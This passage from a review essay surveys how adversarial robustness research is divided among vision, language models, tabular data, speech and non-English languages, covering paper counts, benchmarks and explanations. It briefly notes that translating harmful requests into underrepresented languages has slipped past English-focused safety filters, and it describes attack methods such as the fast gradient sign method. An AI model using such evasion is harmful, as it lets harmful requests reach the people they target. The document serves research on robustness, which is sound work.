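| ICLR | Machine learning | 0.95 |
| ICML | Machine learning | 0.84 |
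| NeurIPS | Machine learning | 0.82 |
| AAAI | Artificial intelligence | 0.71 |

The most extreme ratios are probably based on very few papers. A ratio of exactly 17 most likely means 17 attack papers and one defence paper, in which case a second defence paper would have halved it. The CVPR ratio of 4.64 is somewhat more reliable, because it requires at least 51 attack papers and 11 defence papers.

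The choice of reviews also strongly affects the ratio of attack papers to defence papers. A review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, while one on certified robustness cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the 16 reviews cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. Without the review of black-box attacks the ratio would be 1.10, and without the one on certified robustness it would be 1.92. These two reviews may also explain part of the difference between conferences, if researchers tend to present black-box attacks on image classifiers at vision conferences and mathematical guarantees at machine-learning ones.

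An earlier direct count found a much smaller gap. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) identified more than 400 papers from the previous three years at six leading vision and machine-learning venues. Defence was the main topic of 40% of the papers at the vision venues and about 74% at the machine-learning venues. Even if all the remaining papers were about attacks, the vision venues published only 1.5 attack papers for each defence paper. Vision venues therefore probably do favour attacks, but Zhang's ratios are a poor guide to how much.

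The same survey found that most of the work at machine-learning venues also tested visual models. A NeurIPS paper that defends an image classifier, for example, is counted under a general conference even though it is vision research. Vision therefore has more defences than the ratios for CVPR, ICCV and ECCV suggest. For the same reason, the low ratio at NeurIPS does not mean that there are many defences for tabular data or speech.

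A sample of citations from reviews can show which papers reviewers thought worth discussing, but not what share of all research concerns vision, because the reviews' topics determine what they cite. None of the 16 reviews is devoted to tabular data, and the only one on speech cites 39 attack papers and 20 defence papers. Zhang acknowledges that the sample reflects how reviewers present the field, and that it underrepresents recent work because reviews take time to write. That delay is a particular drawback when assessing research on language models.

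### The move to language models since 2023

Researchers' attention has clearly moved towards language models, but existing counts do not show how far vision's share of robustness research has fallen. No count from 2025 or 2026 gives shares by data type comparable with Adversa's. The closest, by Shapira and colleagues, pools attack papers from 2010 onwards, so it is weak evidence of the present balance. The other recent counts either cover only language models or omit much of the work on images.

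The broadest evidence is about research in general and comes from *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers almost 250,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. By late 2024, language models featured in more than 75% of the papers in its conference collection, which are mostly from language-processing conferences. Among preprints, the share rose nearly eightfold over the period, to roughly 30%, but in the categories for computer vision and machine learning the share stayed below 20%.

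Kostikova and colleagues then used a language model to pick out abstracts that discuss the limitations of language models in some depth, and found 12,261 among the preprints. The model's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 5, agreed with people's ratings about as well as people agreed with each other. One of the two methods for grouping these preprints by topic put 15.9% of them, or about 1,950, under security risks. That is slightly more papers in just over three years than Adversa counted for all kinds of model in the 2010s. Adversa looked for papers about attacks and defences, while Kostikova's team looked for any substantial discussion of a limitation, so the two totals don't measure growth in robustness research.

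Even within research on language models, the number of papers depends heavily on the definition used. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 400 papers on attacks and more than 200 on defences from 2023 to 2025. The total is about a third of the 1,950 papers, although the period is almost as long.

Dataset release dates follow the same pattern. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) catalogues 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Only nine appeared in or before 2020, 16 in 2021, and 17 in 2022. The other 102 (71%) appeared after 2022.

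*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a study of how AI safety research treats racism, has the best recent yearly counts of safety papers. It covers 69,290 papers at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The number grew fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. Safety research also shifted its emphasis from understanding models to attacking and constraining language models.

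Over the six years, Silva counted 422 papers on red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful or forbidden behaviour, and 127 on adversarial robustness. Silva's definition of safety covers highly capable systems, and the detailed coding leaves out a separate category for work on the robustness of narrow models, such as an ordinary image classifier. The ten conferences also don't include CVPR, ICCV or ECCV. Most of the research that gave vision its lead in the older surveys would therefore be missing from the 127, so the counts don't show that researchers at these conferences have largely given up on adversarial robustness.

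Anyone updating the older shares would have to decide whether to count red-teaming as robustness research. Silva's safety category contributes 127 papers if only adversarial robustness counts, and 549 if red-teaming counts too. Red-teaming resembles an adversarial attack in that somebody searches for an input that makes the model fail. But the failure is often a reply that the model should have refused to give, and there may be no original input or single correct label for comparison. A count that includes red-teaming papers will show a much larger move towards text than one that requires a wrong prediction.

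Papers on language models and security raise a similar problem, because many use the models as tools. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) selected 72 papers from more than 1,000 candidates. Roughly half concern the security or safety of the models themselves. The rest use language models for tasks such as finding or repairing flaws in software, and most of these papers would not belong in a count of robustness studies.

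Surveys that cover only language models cannot show what share of robustness research those models account for. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) limits its search to large language models and pre-trained models, then reports the percentage of papers in each category. A paper with several keywords can be counted more than once. The percentages may help a reader find the busier topics within language-model research, but they cannot be used to compare it with research on images, tables or speech.

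Surveys with a wider scope haven't filled the gap. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, reviewed more than twenty years of work and updated their search in March 2026. They started with 437 possible sources and ended with 253 references. They recorded each paper's data type and describe a recent shift towards threats to language models. However, they chose papers partly for being novel or highly cited, so a tally of their references would not represent the field. They also acknowledge that image classification and language processing largely shaped their categories. Tocchetti and colleagues, who searched the literature in 2022, had identified language processing as an area that earlier surveys neglected.

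Continuing the old series would be difficult even with a good sample, because many recent models accept both images and text. If a paper alters a photograph to make such a model write something false, many researchers would file it under language models rather than vision. This was rarely a problem when Adversa chose its categories. A new count would need to record the altered input and the type of model separately. Otherwise, vision's share could fall simply because coders had moved the same kind of experiment to another heading.

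Adversa's 65% is therefore best read as a historical figure for the late 2010s. Vision's current share may well be much lower, even if the number of vision papers has not fallen. A lower share for vision also doesn't mean that the other neglected domains have gained. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of papers on attacks against tabular models rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, then declined in relative terms. They suggest that growing interest in foundation models and generative AI may have contributed. Their collection is too small to establish the cause, but it gives no sign that research on tabular models benefited when attention moved away from images.

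## What is known about tabular data, speech and languages other than English

### Attacks on tabular models

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for every paper that proposes a new attack on tabular models, whatever the application. In February and March 2025 they searched four databases for the phrase "tabular data" together with "adversarial attack" or "adversarial example". Removing duplicates left 853 records, and screening titles and abstracts left 40 papers. They could obtain 36 of these, and 22 of those qualified.

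The team then followed citations to and from the 22 papers and checked the first 100 results from Google Scholar. This produced 102 more candidates, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 53. The database search had missed more than half of the final collection. Eight other papers passed the first screening, but the team could not get their full text. If they were like the papers the team read, about six would have qualified.

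The search phrase probably causes the largest omission, because researchers who attack a malware or intrusion detector usually name the application and may never write "tabular data". The most cited paper in the collection, a 2018 attack on intrusion detection with 426 citations, works on tables but is not presented as research on tabular data in general. Following citations recovers some such papers, but only those with a citation link to a paper the search had already found.

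One of Dyrmishi and colleagues' exclusion rules removes further security research by leaving out attacks that act before the data is converted into a table. Many malware detectors receive a table row of measurements, such as the program's file size or the functions it calls, rather than the program itself. An attacker who adds unused code to the program changes this row indirectly. The rule excludes such attacks even though the model under attack receives a table. They are arguably the better test, because they produce an actual program.

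Adversa's older count gives an idea of how much these rules matter. Its 7.6% for records and network traffic comes to about 147 preprints, if the percentage refers to papers. All of them date from 2019 or earlier, compared with only six of the 53 papers in the tabular review. Part of the difference arises because Adversa also counted defences and attacks on training data. Even so, 53 is better read as a count of papers that propose a new way to alter a table directly than as an estimate of all robustness research on tables.

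The review also cannot show how many defences exist for tabular models, because the team excluded papers mainly about defence, along with those that only apply known attacks or random disturbances. In 19 of the 53 papers it covers, researchers try a new attack on a defended model. Fifteen of those papers use a single defence, and adversarial training is by far the most common choice. Only one of the defences tried was specific to tables. It adds columns computed from the others, and an attacker who does not know about the added columns is likely to leave them inconsistent with the rest.

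Of the papers, 24 present their attack as general, 19 deal with cybersecurity, five with finance and five with other areas, such as industrial control systems and online advertising. None has medicine as its stated focus, though some of the general papers may use medical datasets. The healthcare review described earlier also found no attacks among its 271 combinations on tables. The two teams searched in very different ways, so the gap is probably real.

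### Tabular foundation models

Newer work studies tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on synthetic tables. A bank, for example, could give such a model several thousand past loan applications with their outcomes, which researchers call the context, followed by a new application. The model would then predict the new application's outcome without further training.

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on three datasets covering credit applications, phishing web addresses and the survival of intensive-care patients. Their strongest attack satisfies each dataset's feasibility constraints. It first uses the model's gradients and, where that fails, switches to a slower gradient-free search.

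On the credit data, robust accuracy fell to 8.5% for TabPFNv2 and 10.2% for TabICL, both foundation models, compared with 52.6% for the most robust of seven conventional models. Comparing them with only the best conventional model is somewhat harsh. Djilani and colleagues conclude that, across all three datasets, foundation models are about as vulnerable as conventional ones and sometimes more so.

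They assume an attacker who knows the model's weights and its context. A loan applicant would be unlikely to have access to other customers' records, so the 8.5% describes a worst case. But the foundation models were also vulnerable to adversarial examples that the team prepared on a different model, which requires much less knowledge. The team could also use a foundation model, which needs little data to set up, to prepare attacks that worked on random forests and XGBoost, two standard tabular models that combine many decision trees.

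In the most promising defence, Djilani and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and gradually replaced rows in the context with attacked versions, which raised robust accuracy on the credit data from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%. Retraining the weights on adversarial examples helped less. Both results are far below the 81.5% that a conventional model reached on the same data after adversarial training.

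The team measured robust accuracy only on inputs from the positive class, so their percentages are not comparable with figures that cover all inputs. The foundation models accept at most 500 columns, so the team had to leave out the malware dataset, which has 24,222 columns, and the botnet dataset, which has 756. Phishing was therefore the only security task in the study.

### Realistic evaluation of tabular models

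*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents AURORA, a tool that runs several attacks on a model. It gives less weight to altered rows that are invalid or very far from the original, so that impossible rows don't make an attack look more effective than it is.

They demonstrated it on a model that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of several attacks. The model uses four columns: the number of bytes sent, the longest gap between packets, the protocol, and the state of the connection. It was 99.74% accurate on ordinary data. They then attacked 1,000 records.

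HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the model's predictions by writing numbers as large as 247,739 into columns that can only hold 0 or 1. When AURORA discounted the impossible rows, the figure fell to 0.12%. A version of HopSkipJump that repairs invalid values changed 42.9% of the predictions, and its figure stayed the same after the adjustment. A2PM, an attack designed for tables, changed 89.2% and took 0.17 seconds, compared with more than three minutes for HopSkipJump.

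AURORA also combines the results into a score from 0 to 100:

$$\text{score} = 100 - \frac{a + m + d}{3}$$

Here $a$ is the adjusted share of malicious records that an attack gets the model to classify as harmless, $m$ is the adjusted share of predictions that change, and $d$ is the percentage by which accuracy falls. The worst-case score uses the most effective attack for each objective.

| Attacks used | $a$ | $m$ | $d$ | Worst-case score |
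|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to tables | 84.5 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 13 |
| Designed for images, without constraints | 0.1 | 0.1 | 81.1 | 73 |

On the tool's own scale, 13 is "not robust" and 73 is "robust", although both scores are for the same model. Discounting impossible rows rightly removes false evidence of weakness, but the realistic attack that should have replaced them is still missing. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score only shows how a user could misjudge the model by testing it with the wrong attacks.

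Their standard of realism is also fairly loose. AURORA reduces an attack's weight only if the distance from the original row exceeds a threshold, which was about 4 in this test. Changing one category to another adds 2 to the distance, so an attack could change both the protocol and the connection state without penalty. The constrained HopSkipJump, with a typical distance of 4, seems to have done this. The rows are valid entries in a table, but the checks do not establish that an attacker could send such traffic, or that the traffic would still do harm.

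### Human languages

For languages other than English, the available counts cover research on the safety of language models, which only partly overlaps with robustness. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scientific society for language processing. They selected papers by searching abstracts for "safe" or "safety" and discarded 28% as false positives.

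English-only papers outnumbered papers on other languages by five papers in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Even Chinese received only about a tenth as much attention as English. Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing. It did grow in number of papers, but English's share may not have risen. *Whose Safety?* counted safety papers at a different set of conferences and found an increase from 34 to 580 over the same years. The gap and the field therefore both grew about 17-fold, as expected if English's share stayed constant.

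The review gives no overall percentage for English-only papers. The nearest figure comes from *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), which reports that 78.5% of the 144 datasets in the SafetyPrompts catalogue are exclusively in English. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of the English-only papers never name the language they studied. A search for the word "English" would miss these papers, so coders calculating the share of English-only papers have to look at the data.

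Krasnodębska and colleagues examined 43 studies that go beyond English, published between June 2021 and June 2025. The datasets in these studies cover 111 languages, but one dataset alone covers 107 of them, and the most common number of languages in a dataset is one. Chinese appears in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appear in one each. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the most digital resources, and 8% include one from the group with almost none.

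These numbers probably understate the work on large languages. The team excluded single-language papers as too similar to the rest, although ten of the datasets they describe cover only one language. They also stopped reading search results after two pages without a relevant study.

Only 30% of the datasets explicitly include adversarial examples, and only 11 of the 43 studies propose a way to make models safer. Many datasets are machine-translated from English prompts, and the translations can contain grammatical errors or miss risks that matter locally.

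Translation can itself serve as an attack. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers got past filters designed mainly for English by translating a harmful request into an underrepresented language. The paper also notes that a safety test may mistake a model's poor grammar in a language for a safety failure. Robustness tests therefore need a baseline in the same language. For example, if a model's accuracy in Nyanja falls from 60% to 55% under attack, its problem is more with the language than with robustness.

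Neither review covers ordinary robustness tests, such as measuring a Polish spam filter's accuracy on messages with typos, unless the researchers describe their work as safety research. The amount of such testing in languages other than English is still unknown.

### Speech

The older surveys contain little about speech beyond a small share for audio, so benchmarks are a better guide to what researchers test. The most detailed is *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024), which tests systems that turn speech into text. Earlier benchmarks usually covered one problem each, such as echo, background noise or accents. Developers chose different benchmarks for their own models, so the published results were hard to compare.

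Shah and colleagues alter clean recordings in 114 ways, including background noise, echo, changes of speed and pitch, and adversarial attacks. They also use real recordings of accented speech and of conversation at meetings and dinner parties, which software cannot easily imitate. The study covers only English and Spanish, with accented speech in both. The accented speech excludes US English, and the Spanish tests do not include meetings or dinner parties.

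The basic measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. The benchmark measures how much this rate rises above its level on clean speech. For ordinary disturbances it also adjusts for difficulty, counting errors more heavily when the sound quality is only slightly worse. The table gives English results for three of the models.

| Model | Word error rate on clean speech (%) | Adjusted rise, ordinary disturbances | Rise under attacks tailored to each recording (points) |
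|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 13.0 | 53.6 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 17.5 | 61.7 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 42.4 | 31.1 |

Canary ranked first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a widely used comparison based on natural recordings, but fifth here under ordinary disturbances, while Whisper large rose from tenth to first. Under attack, wav2vec degrades the least, although it is the weakest of the three against noise and accents. Choosing a speech model for its resistance to noise could therefore mean choosing one that is easier to attack.

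The results also vary by language. Whisper's error rate rose more in Spanish than in English for almost every kind of disturbance. Canary was robust to most disturbances in Spanish, but its error rate rose by 205 percentage points on accented Spanish. The rate can exceed 100% because the model may add words that nobody said. Testing only English or averaging over languages would hide this failure. Shah and colleagues have published scripts for applying most of the tests to other languages, so extending the coverage mainly requires recordings.

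*GigaSpeechBench* (2026) has ten hours of speech for each of six English accents (Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Filipino, Scottish and Singaporean) and finds that models still do substantially worse on them than on standard English. It also has ten hours for each of six Chinese dialects. The references are transcripts for five of the dialects but Mandarin translations for Min, so the Min score measures a different task.

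*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) tests speech recognition on emotional speech, English accents, background music or noise, and conversations in which people talk over each other. It sorts accents under three schemes: by whether English is a native, second or foreign language where the speaker comes from, by whether the speaker is native, and by whether the accent is standard American. A Scottish speaker counts as native under the second scheme but is grouped with Japanese learners of English under the third. A result for "non-standard accents" is hard to interpret without knowing which scheme produced it.

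### Signs of thin coverage

Of the 53 papers on tabular attacks, five are on a preprint server and the other 48 are spread over 45 conferences, workshops and journals, none of which published more than three. This is only weak evidence of fragmented research, because people use tables in many fields and publish in their own. It matters more when combined with findings by Dyrmishi and colleagues on 14 attacks that train a second model to generate the adversarial examples. Twelve of these attacks use the same basic design, yet the papers that introduce them seldom compare them with one another. The one paper that compared them directly found most of them weaker than attacks based on gradients or search.

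The range of tasks is narrow too. Of the 61 attacks in the 53 papers, 58 target classification, and 40 of the papers deal only with problems with two possible answers. A lender can find many attacks on a model that approves or refuses loans, but very few on one that sets the credit limit. Safety tests in languages other than English are similarly narrow. Most check only whether the model refuses a harmful request, so they miss cases in which it accepts a user's dangerous assumption without challenging it, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* argues.

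Tabular researchers rarely use the same data. The 53 papers in the review use 61 datasets, and more than half of these appear in only one paper (the review gives the number as 32 in one place and 34 in another). Only five datasets appear in more than four papers. Some datasets, such as a table of iris measurements from 1936, have no plausible attacker. Experiments are also hard to repeat, because only 21 of the 61 attacks have public code. Researchers in multilingual safety do share some datasets, but they name and define the types of harm so differently that Krasnodębska and colleagues found it difficult to merge the results.

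Some of the evidence on tables comes from papers that are mainly about images. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares neural networks with kernel machines, an older type of model that makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples. It uses five image datasets and three tabular ones, and puts the tabular results in an appendix. It tests several attacks and nine types of model on images, but only one attack and three types of model on tables. One of its main findings, that kernel machines can be nearly as robust as neural networks after adversarial training, is based only on images because the tabular experiments included no adversarially trained networks.

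Even two studies of the same application may report no results in common. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a credit-scoring model by changing each column by at most a twentieth of its standard deviation. Baviskar measured the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. A simple attack reduced the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658, and Baviskar estimates that the attacks raised the expected loss on the loans by about 5%.

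This result can't be compared directly with the 8.5% robust accuracy that Djilani and colleagues reported for TabPFNv2 on credit data. They used a different model and dataset, allowed much larger changes under different constraints, and measured wrong decisions instead of rankings. An attack can push many applicants just across the approval threshold while barely changing their order, so the same model could produce both results. A lender cannot tell from the two papers which of these differences made one model look so much weaker.

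## Why some domains are studied more than others

Researchers have offered several explanations for why robustness is studied most in computer vision: shared benchmarks, the form of the input, the secrecy of data in other domains, the history of the field, and the incentives of academic publishing. Most of the evidence comes from studies with other aims, and none of these studies compares the explanations.

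A large public collection of X-rays makes every kind of machine learning on X-rays easier, so it should increase the number of robustness papers about X-rays, but not necessarily their share of all X-ray papers. The activity index could therefore stay the same. An attack method that works only on images should increase both. The surveys across domains give only raw shares, which can't distinguish between the two effects.

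### Benchmarks

If benchmarks attract research, domains with well-known public datasets should have more robustness studies, and the number should rise after a dataset appears. Nearly half of the combinations counted in the healthcare review described earlier concern lung medicine, gynaecology or neurology, which the review attributes to datasets that are easy to obtain. The datasets it cites include ChestX-ray8 for lung medicine, a public collection of 108,948 chest X-rays covering eight diseases, and The Cancer Genome Atlas for omics, a public collection of genomes for cancer research.

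Both datasets probably helped, but the review's evidence for this is that they exist. The review's other explanation, for the gaps in the least-studied areas, is that there is little machine-learning research of any kind there. If that is right, robustness may make up an ordinary share of the research in those areas. A dataset can also bring researchers to a domain without determining which kinds of robustness they study. Omics has a famous public dataset, for example, but none of the omics combinations involves an adversarial attack.

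Researchers cluster heavily around a few datasets. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that catalogued papers, datasets and results. The most popular 5% of vision datasets were used in as many papers as all the other vision datasets combined. For language, the figure was 10%. Part of this concentration is due to age, since older datasets have had more time to gain users. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the top 21% in vision and the top 22% in language were used in as many papers as the rest.

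Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentration changed over time. They used the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is 0 if researchers working on a task use all its datasets equally often, and 1 if they all use the same one. For $n$ datasets, where $x_i$ is the number of times researchers used dataset $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average, the version for small samples is:

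$$G_s = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Suppose a task has four datasets, and researchers used one of them 70 times and the others 10 times each. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly use is spread across the datasets. Three pairs of datasets differ by 60 uses, and the formula counts each pair twice, so the differences add up to 360. The coefficient is 4/3 × 360 / (2 × 16 × 25) = 0.60, where 4/3 corrects for the small number of datasets. The median across all tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for the size and age of each task.

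The rise was weaker in language processing, but vision did not differ significantly from the full sample. Concentration within tasks therefore seems to be a general feature of machine-learning research, and it can't by itself explain why vision has more robustness papers than speech. A more relevant finding is that in the median vision task, about 72% of papers used datasets built for a different task, compared with 27% in language processing. Vision researchers who turn to robustness can likewise start with a familiar dataset instead of building one.

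The number of benchmarks alone doesn't account for the size of vision's lead over language. Ott and colleagues counted 1,100 active vision benchmarks in 2020, the peak year, and 432 for language, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, but Shapira and colleagues found ten times as many attack papers on vision as on language between 2017 and 2021. Either a few well-known datasets matter far more than the total number of benchmarks, or most of the difference has another cause.

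Researchers who work with tabular data haven't lacked public datasets either. A table of German credit customers dates from 1994, four years before MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. However, the credit table's documentation mixes up or misdescribes the values of eight columns, according to Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024) in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*. For example, it lists tenants as homeowners. Groemping donated a corrected version in 2019, but the original has still been widely used. These errors matter little for comparing the accuracy of two models, but much more for deciding which changes a loan applicant could plausibly make.

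Researchers working on tabular data have not agreed on which datasets to use. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe a similar situation in recommender systems, where researchers can choose data and settings that suit their own method. The 53 papers on tabular attacks use 61 datasets, so researchers in that area have the same freedom.

### RobustBench and the order of events

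Vision also has a benchmark built specifically for robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) created *RobustBench* to find out which published defences worked, because weak tests had made many look stronger than they were. The benchmark fixes the data, the perturbation budget, the attack, and the kinds of model allowed.

The leaderboards use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). On the two CIFAR datasets, an attack may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8 (an L-infinity budget of 8/255). A separate leaderboard uses an L2 budget of 0.5. The L-infinity budget for ImageNet is 4/255. Other leaderboards report average accuracy under common corruptions such as blur, rather than worst-case accuracy.

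The standard attack, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn. Three use the model's gradients, and one only sends inputs and reads the outputs. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed, so an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. The attacks have no settings to tune, so nobody can make a defence look good by choosing weak settings. On an early CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the best model classified 92.23% of ordinary images correctly, but only 66.56% under the strongest known attack. Croce and colleagues also published more than 80 of the models to download and attack.

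RobustBench excludes models that have zero gradients, give partly random answers, or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because such models often make standard attacks fail without being more robust. Excluding models with zero gradients is reasonable for neural networks, but it would also rule out ordinary decision trees, including the random forests and XGBoost models that many people use for tabular data. A tabular benchmark therefore can't just copy RobustBench's rules.

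RobustBench has influenced how researchers test image models. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), AutoAttack came to dominate robustness evaluations. The paper also criticises the default perturbation budget of 8/255 as unrealistically strong, because simple detectors can spot almost all the altered images. If that criticism is right, a shared benchmark can concentrate research on one threat model even if real attackers would behave differently.

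The boom in image robustness research began before RobustBench, so the benchmark cannot have started it. Croce and colleagues note that there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. Research on tables also grew without a robustness benchmark. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of papers on tabular attacks rose until 2021, but TabularBench, a comparable benchmark for tables, appeared only in 2024. The relative decline after 2021 is harder to interpret. Researchers may have moved to language models, but interest may also have faded because there was no common benchmark.

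General-purpose datasets are a plausible original cause of vision's lead in robustness research. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both date from 2009, several years before researchers used gradients to fool image classifiers. Robustness benchmarks appeared too late to be a plausible original cause of that lead.

Popular domains attract people who build benchmarks, so a domain's popularity could explain its benchmarks rather than the reverse, even when the dataset came first. RobustBench's creators, for example, were responding to a large and confusing literature. Koch and colleagues suggest that benchmarking has a "Matthew effect", in which successful datasets and the institutions behind them gain more and more attention. By June 2021, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Popularity and benchmarks probably reinforce each other, and studies of concentration can't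 show which contributed more.

In at least one case, shared tasks helped to change what researchers worked on rather than simply following popularity. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA introduced them in the late 1980s, after AI researchers had repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised. Researchers received public training data, and DARPA judged their systems on unseen data, which helped to shift AI research towards machine learning. But DARPA also controlled much of the funding, so the case doesn't show that a benchmark would have had this effect on its own. Many benchmarks attract little interest. Ott and colleagues found that only about half had results from three or more dates.

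### The form of the input

Small changes to an image are easy to define and compute. The fast gradient sign method, one of the first attacks on neural networks, needs only one formula:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(h(x), y)\right)$$

For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether a brighter or darker value would increase the loss. The attack then changes the pixel's value by $\epsilon$ in that direction. The result is a valid image as long as every value stays within the permitted range.

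The formula doesn't work directly on words, because an attacker can't add a small amount to a word such as "loan". A language model converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The attacker can shift those numbers, but the new list usually doesn't correspond to any word. Categories in a table cause the same problem.

With decision trees, the model itself makes gradient-based attacks difficult. Suppose a tree approves a loan if the applicant has savings of at least 5,000 euros. The gradient is zero at both 1,000 and 4,999 euros, so it doesn't show that one more euro would change the decision in the second case. An attacker has to try different values or analyse the structure of the tree instead.

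Tocchetti and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for vision's lead. They mention that perturbations are hard to define for data such as word embeddings. They also argue that pictures are unusually complex, with many features to alter and many ways to measure the distance between them. Finally, they suggest that machine-learning researchers and people in an application field don't always mean the same thing by "robustness".

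Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues (2024) give an example of such a mismatch in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning*. Engineers who design control systems often want a guarantee of Lyapunov stability, which roughly means that a system stays near its intended state after a small disturbance. The usual measures of adversarial robustness don't provide this guarantee. Engineers may therefore be studying a closely related problem in papers that a search for "adversarial robustness" would miss, which would make the gap in coverage look larger than it is.

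If the form of the input matters, vision's lead should be greatest for adversarial attacks, which often depend on small calculated changes. It should be smaller for missing data and distribution shift, which can be studied without gradients or a measure of distance between inputs. The healthcare counts fit this pattern. Images make up 90% of the combinations on adversarial attacks but about a third of all combinations. Most of the other attacks were on ECGs, which are also continuous signals.

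This is the best evidence for the explanation, because the same reviewers searched for and classified all the studies. Gaps in their search could explain this pattern only if they missed studies of attacks on tabular data much more often than studies of attacks on images.

Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Vision also leads in the little work on natural perturbations that Tocchetti and colleagues found, even though a typing error in a table is about as easy to simulate as blur in a photograph. A speech recording is a long series of continuous numbers, so gradient attacks work on it much as they do on images, but audio made up only 4.1% of Adversa's count. This may be because speech is a smaller field.

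The argument about the complexity of pictures is even weaker. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The malware dataset that Djilani and colleagues had to leave out has 24,222 columns. The existence of many ways to measure the distance between pictures may also be a sign that researchers haven't found a satisfactory one.

Difficulty has not stopped research when interest was strong enough. Text is hard to attack because it is made of separate words, yet attacks on language models have become one of the most active areas of the field. The form of the input probably affects how much work an attack takes, and therefore how many researchers attempt one when they have easier options. This explanation would be much weaker if good attack software for tables became widely available and the number of tabular attack papers did not increase.

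### Secrecy

Hospitals, banks and security companies can't freely publish their data. Patient records and loan applications contain personal information, and releasing examples of detected attacks may help attackers. If these limits hold research back, domains with private data should have few studies, most of them using the same few public datasets.

There is little direct evidence. Koch and colleagues mention in passing that a large dataset may require privileged data, such as anonymised medical records or self-driving car logs, which only a few elite institutions can obtain. They offer this as one legitimate reason for concentration but do not measure its effect.

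Tocchetti and colleagues describe how secrecy can hinder robustness research. To test a model against natural perturbations, researchers have to know what kinds of data it will receive in use, and contracts or privacy rules may prevent them from finding out. For example, a university team may have an old public table of loan applications but no access to the errors customers make on a bank's current form. The team can attack a model trained on the table, but it has to guess which natural perturbations are realistic.

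Secrecy does not seem to be a general explanation. Medical data are among the most sensitive, yet the healthcare review found 274 robustness studies, and both datasets it credits contain patient information. Security data are also sensitive, but 19 of the 53 papers on tabular attacks deal with cybersecurity and only five with finance. Security researchers can generate network traffic in a laboratory, whereas lenders can't easily generate realistic records of borrowers who later repay or default. Whether researchers can substitute other data may therefore matter more than how sensitive the original data are.

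Photographs of faces are also personal data, but vision researchers used them anyway. Koch and colleagues examined the eight most used face-recognition datasets. The creators had retracted two of them, one because of serious ethical violations. So part of vision's advantage may be that researchers could collect photographs from the internet without asking anyone, which they couldn't do with bank records.

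Secrecy may also hide research that already exists. A bank that tests its fraud detector has little reason to publish the weaknesses it finds. The number of papers would then underestimate how much the industry knows, though outsiders couldn't use that knowledge. Finance would be a good place to test whether a lack of data limits research. If it does, releasing a large, recent and realistic set of loan applications should lead to more robustness papers on credit scoring. If the release had no such effect, a lack of data was probably not the main obstacle.

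### The early start in security

An early start does not give a domain a lasting advantage, since security started early and is not ahead of vision today. Tekeste and colleagues trace research on attacks back to the early 2000s, when Matsumoto and colleagues used fake fingerprints to fool recognition systems. Dalvi and colleagues then showed that slight changes to spam messages could get them past linear filters, which add up a score for each word. Lowd and Meek later developed "good word" attacks.

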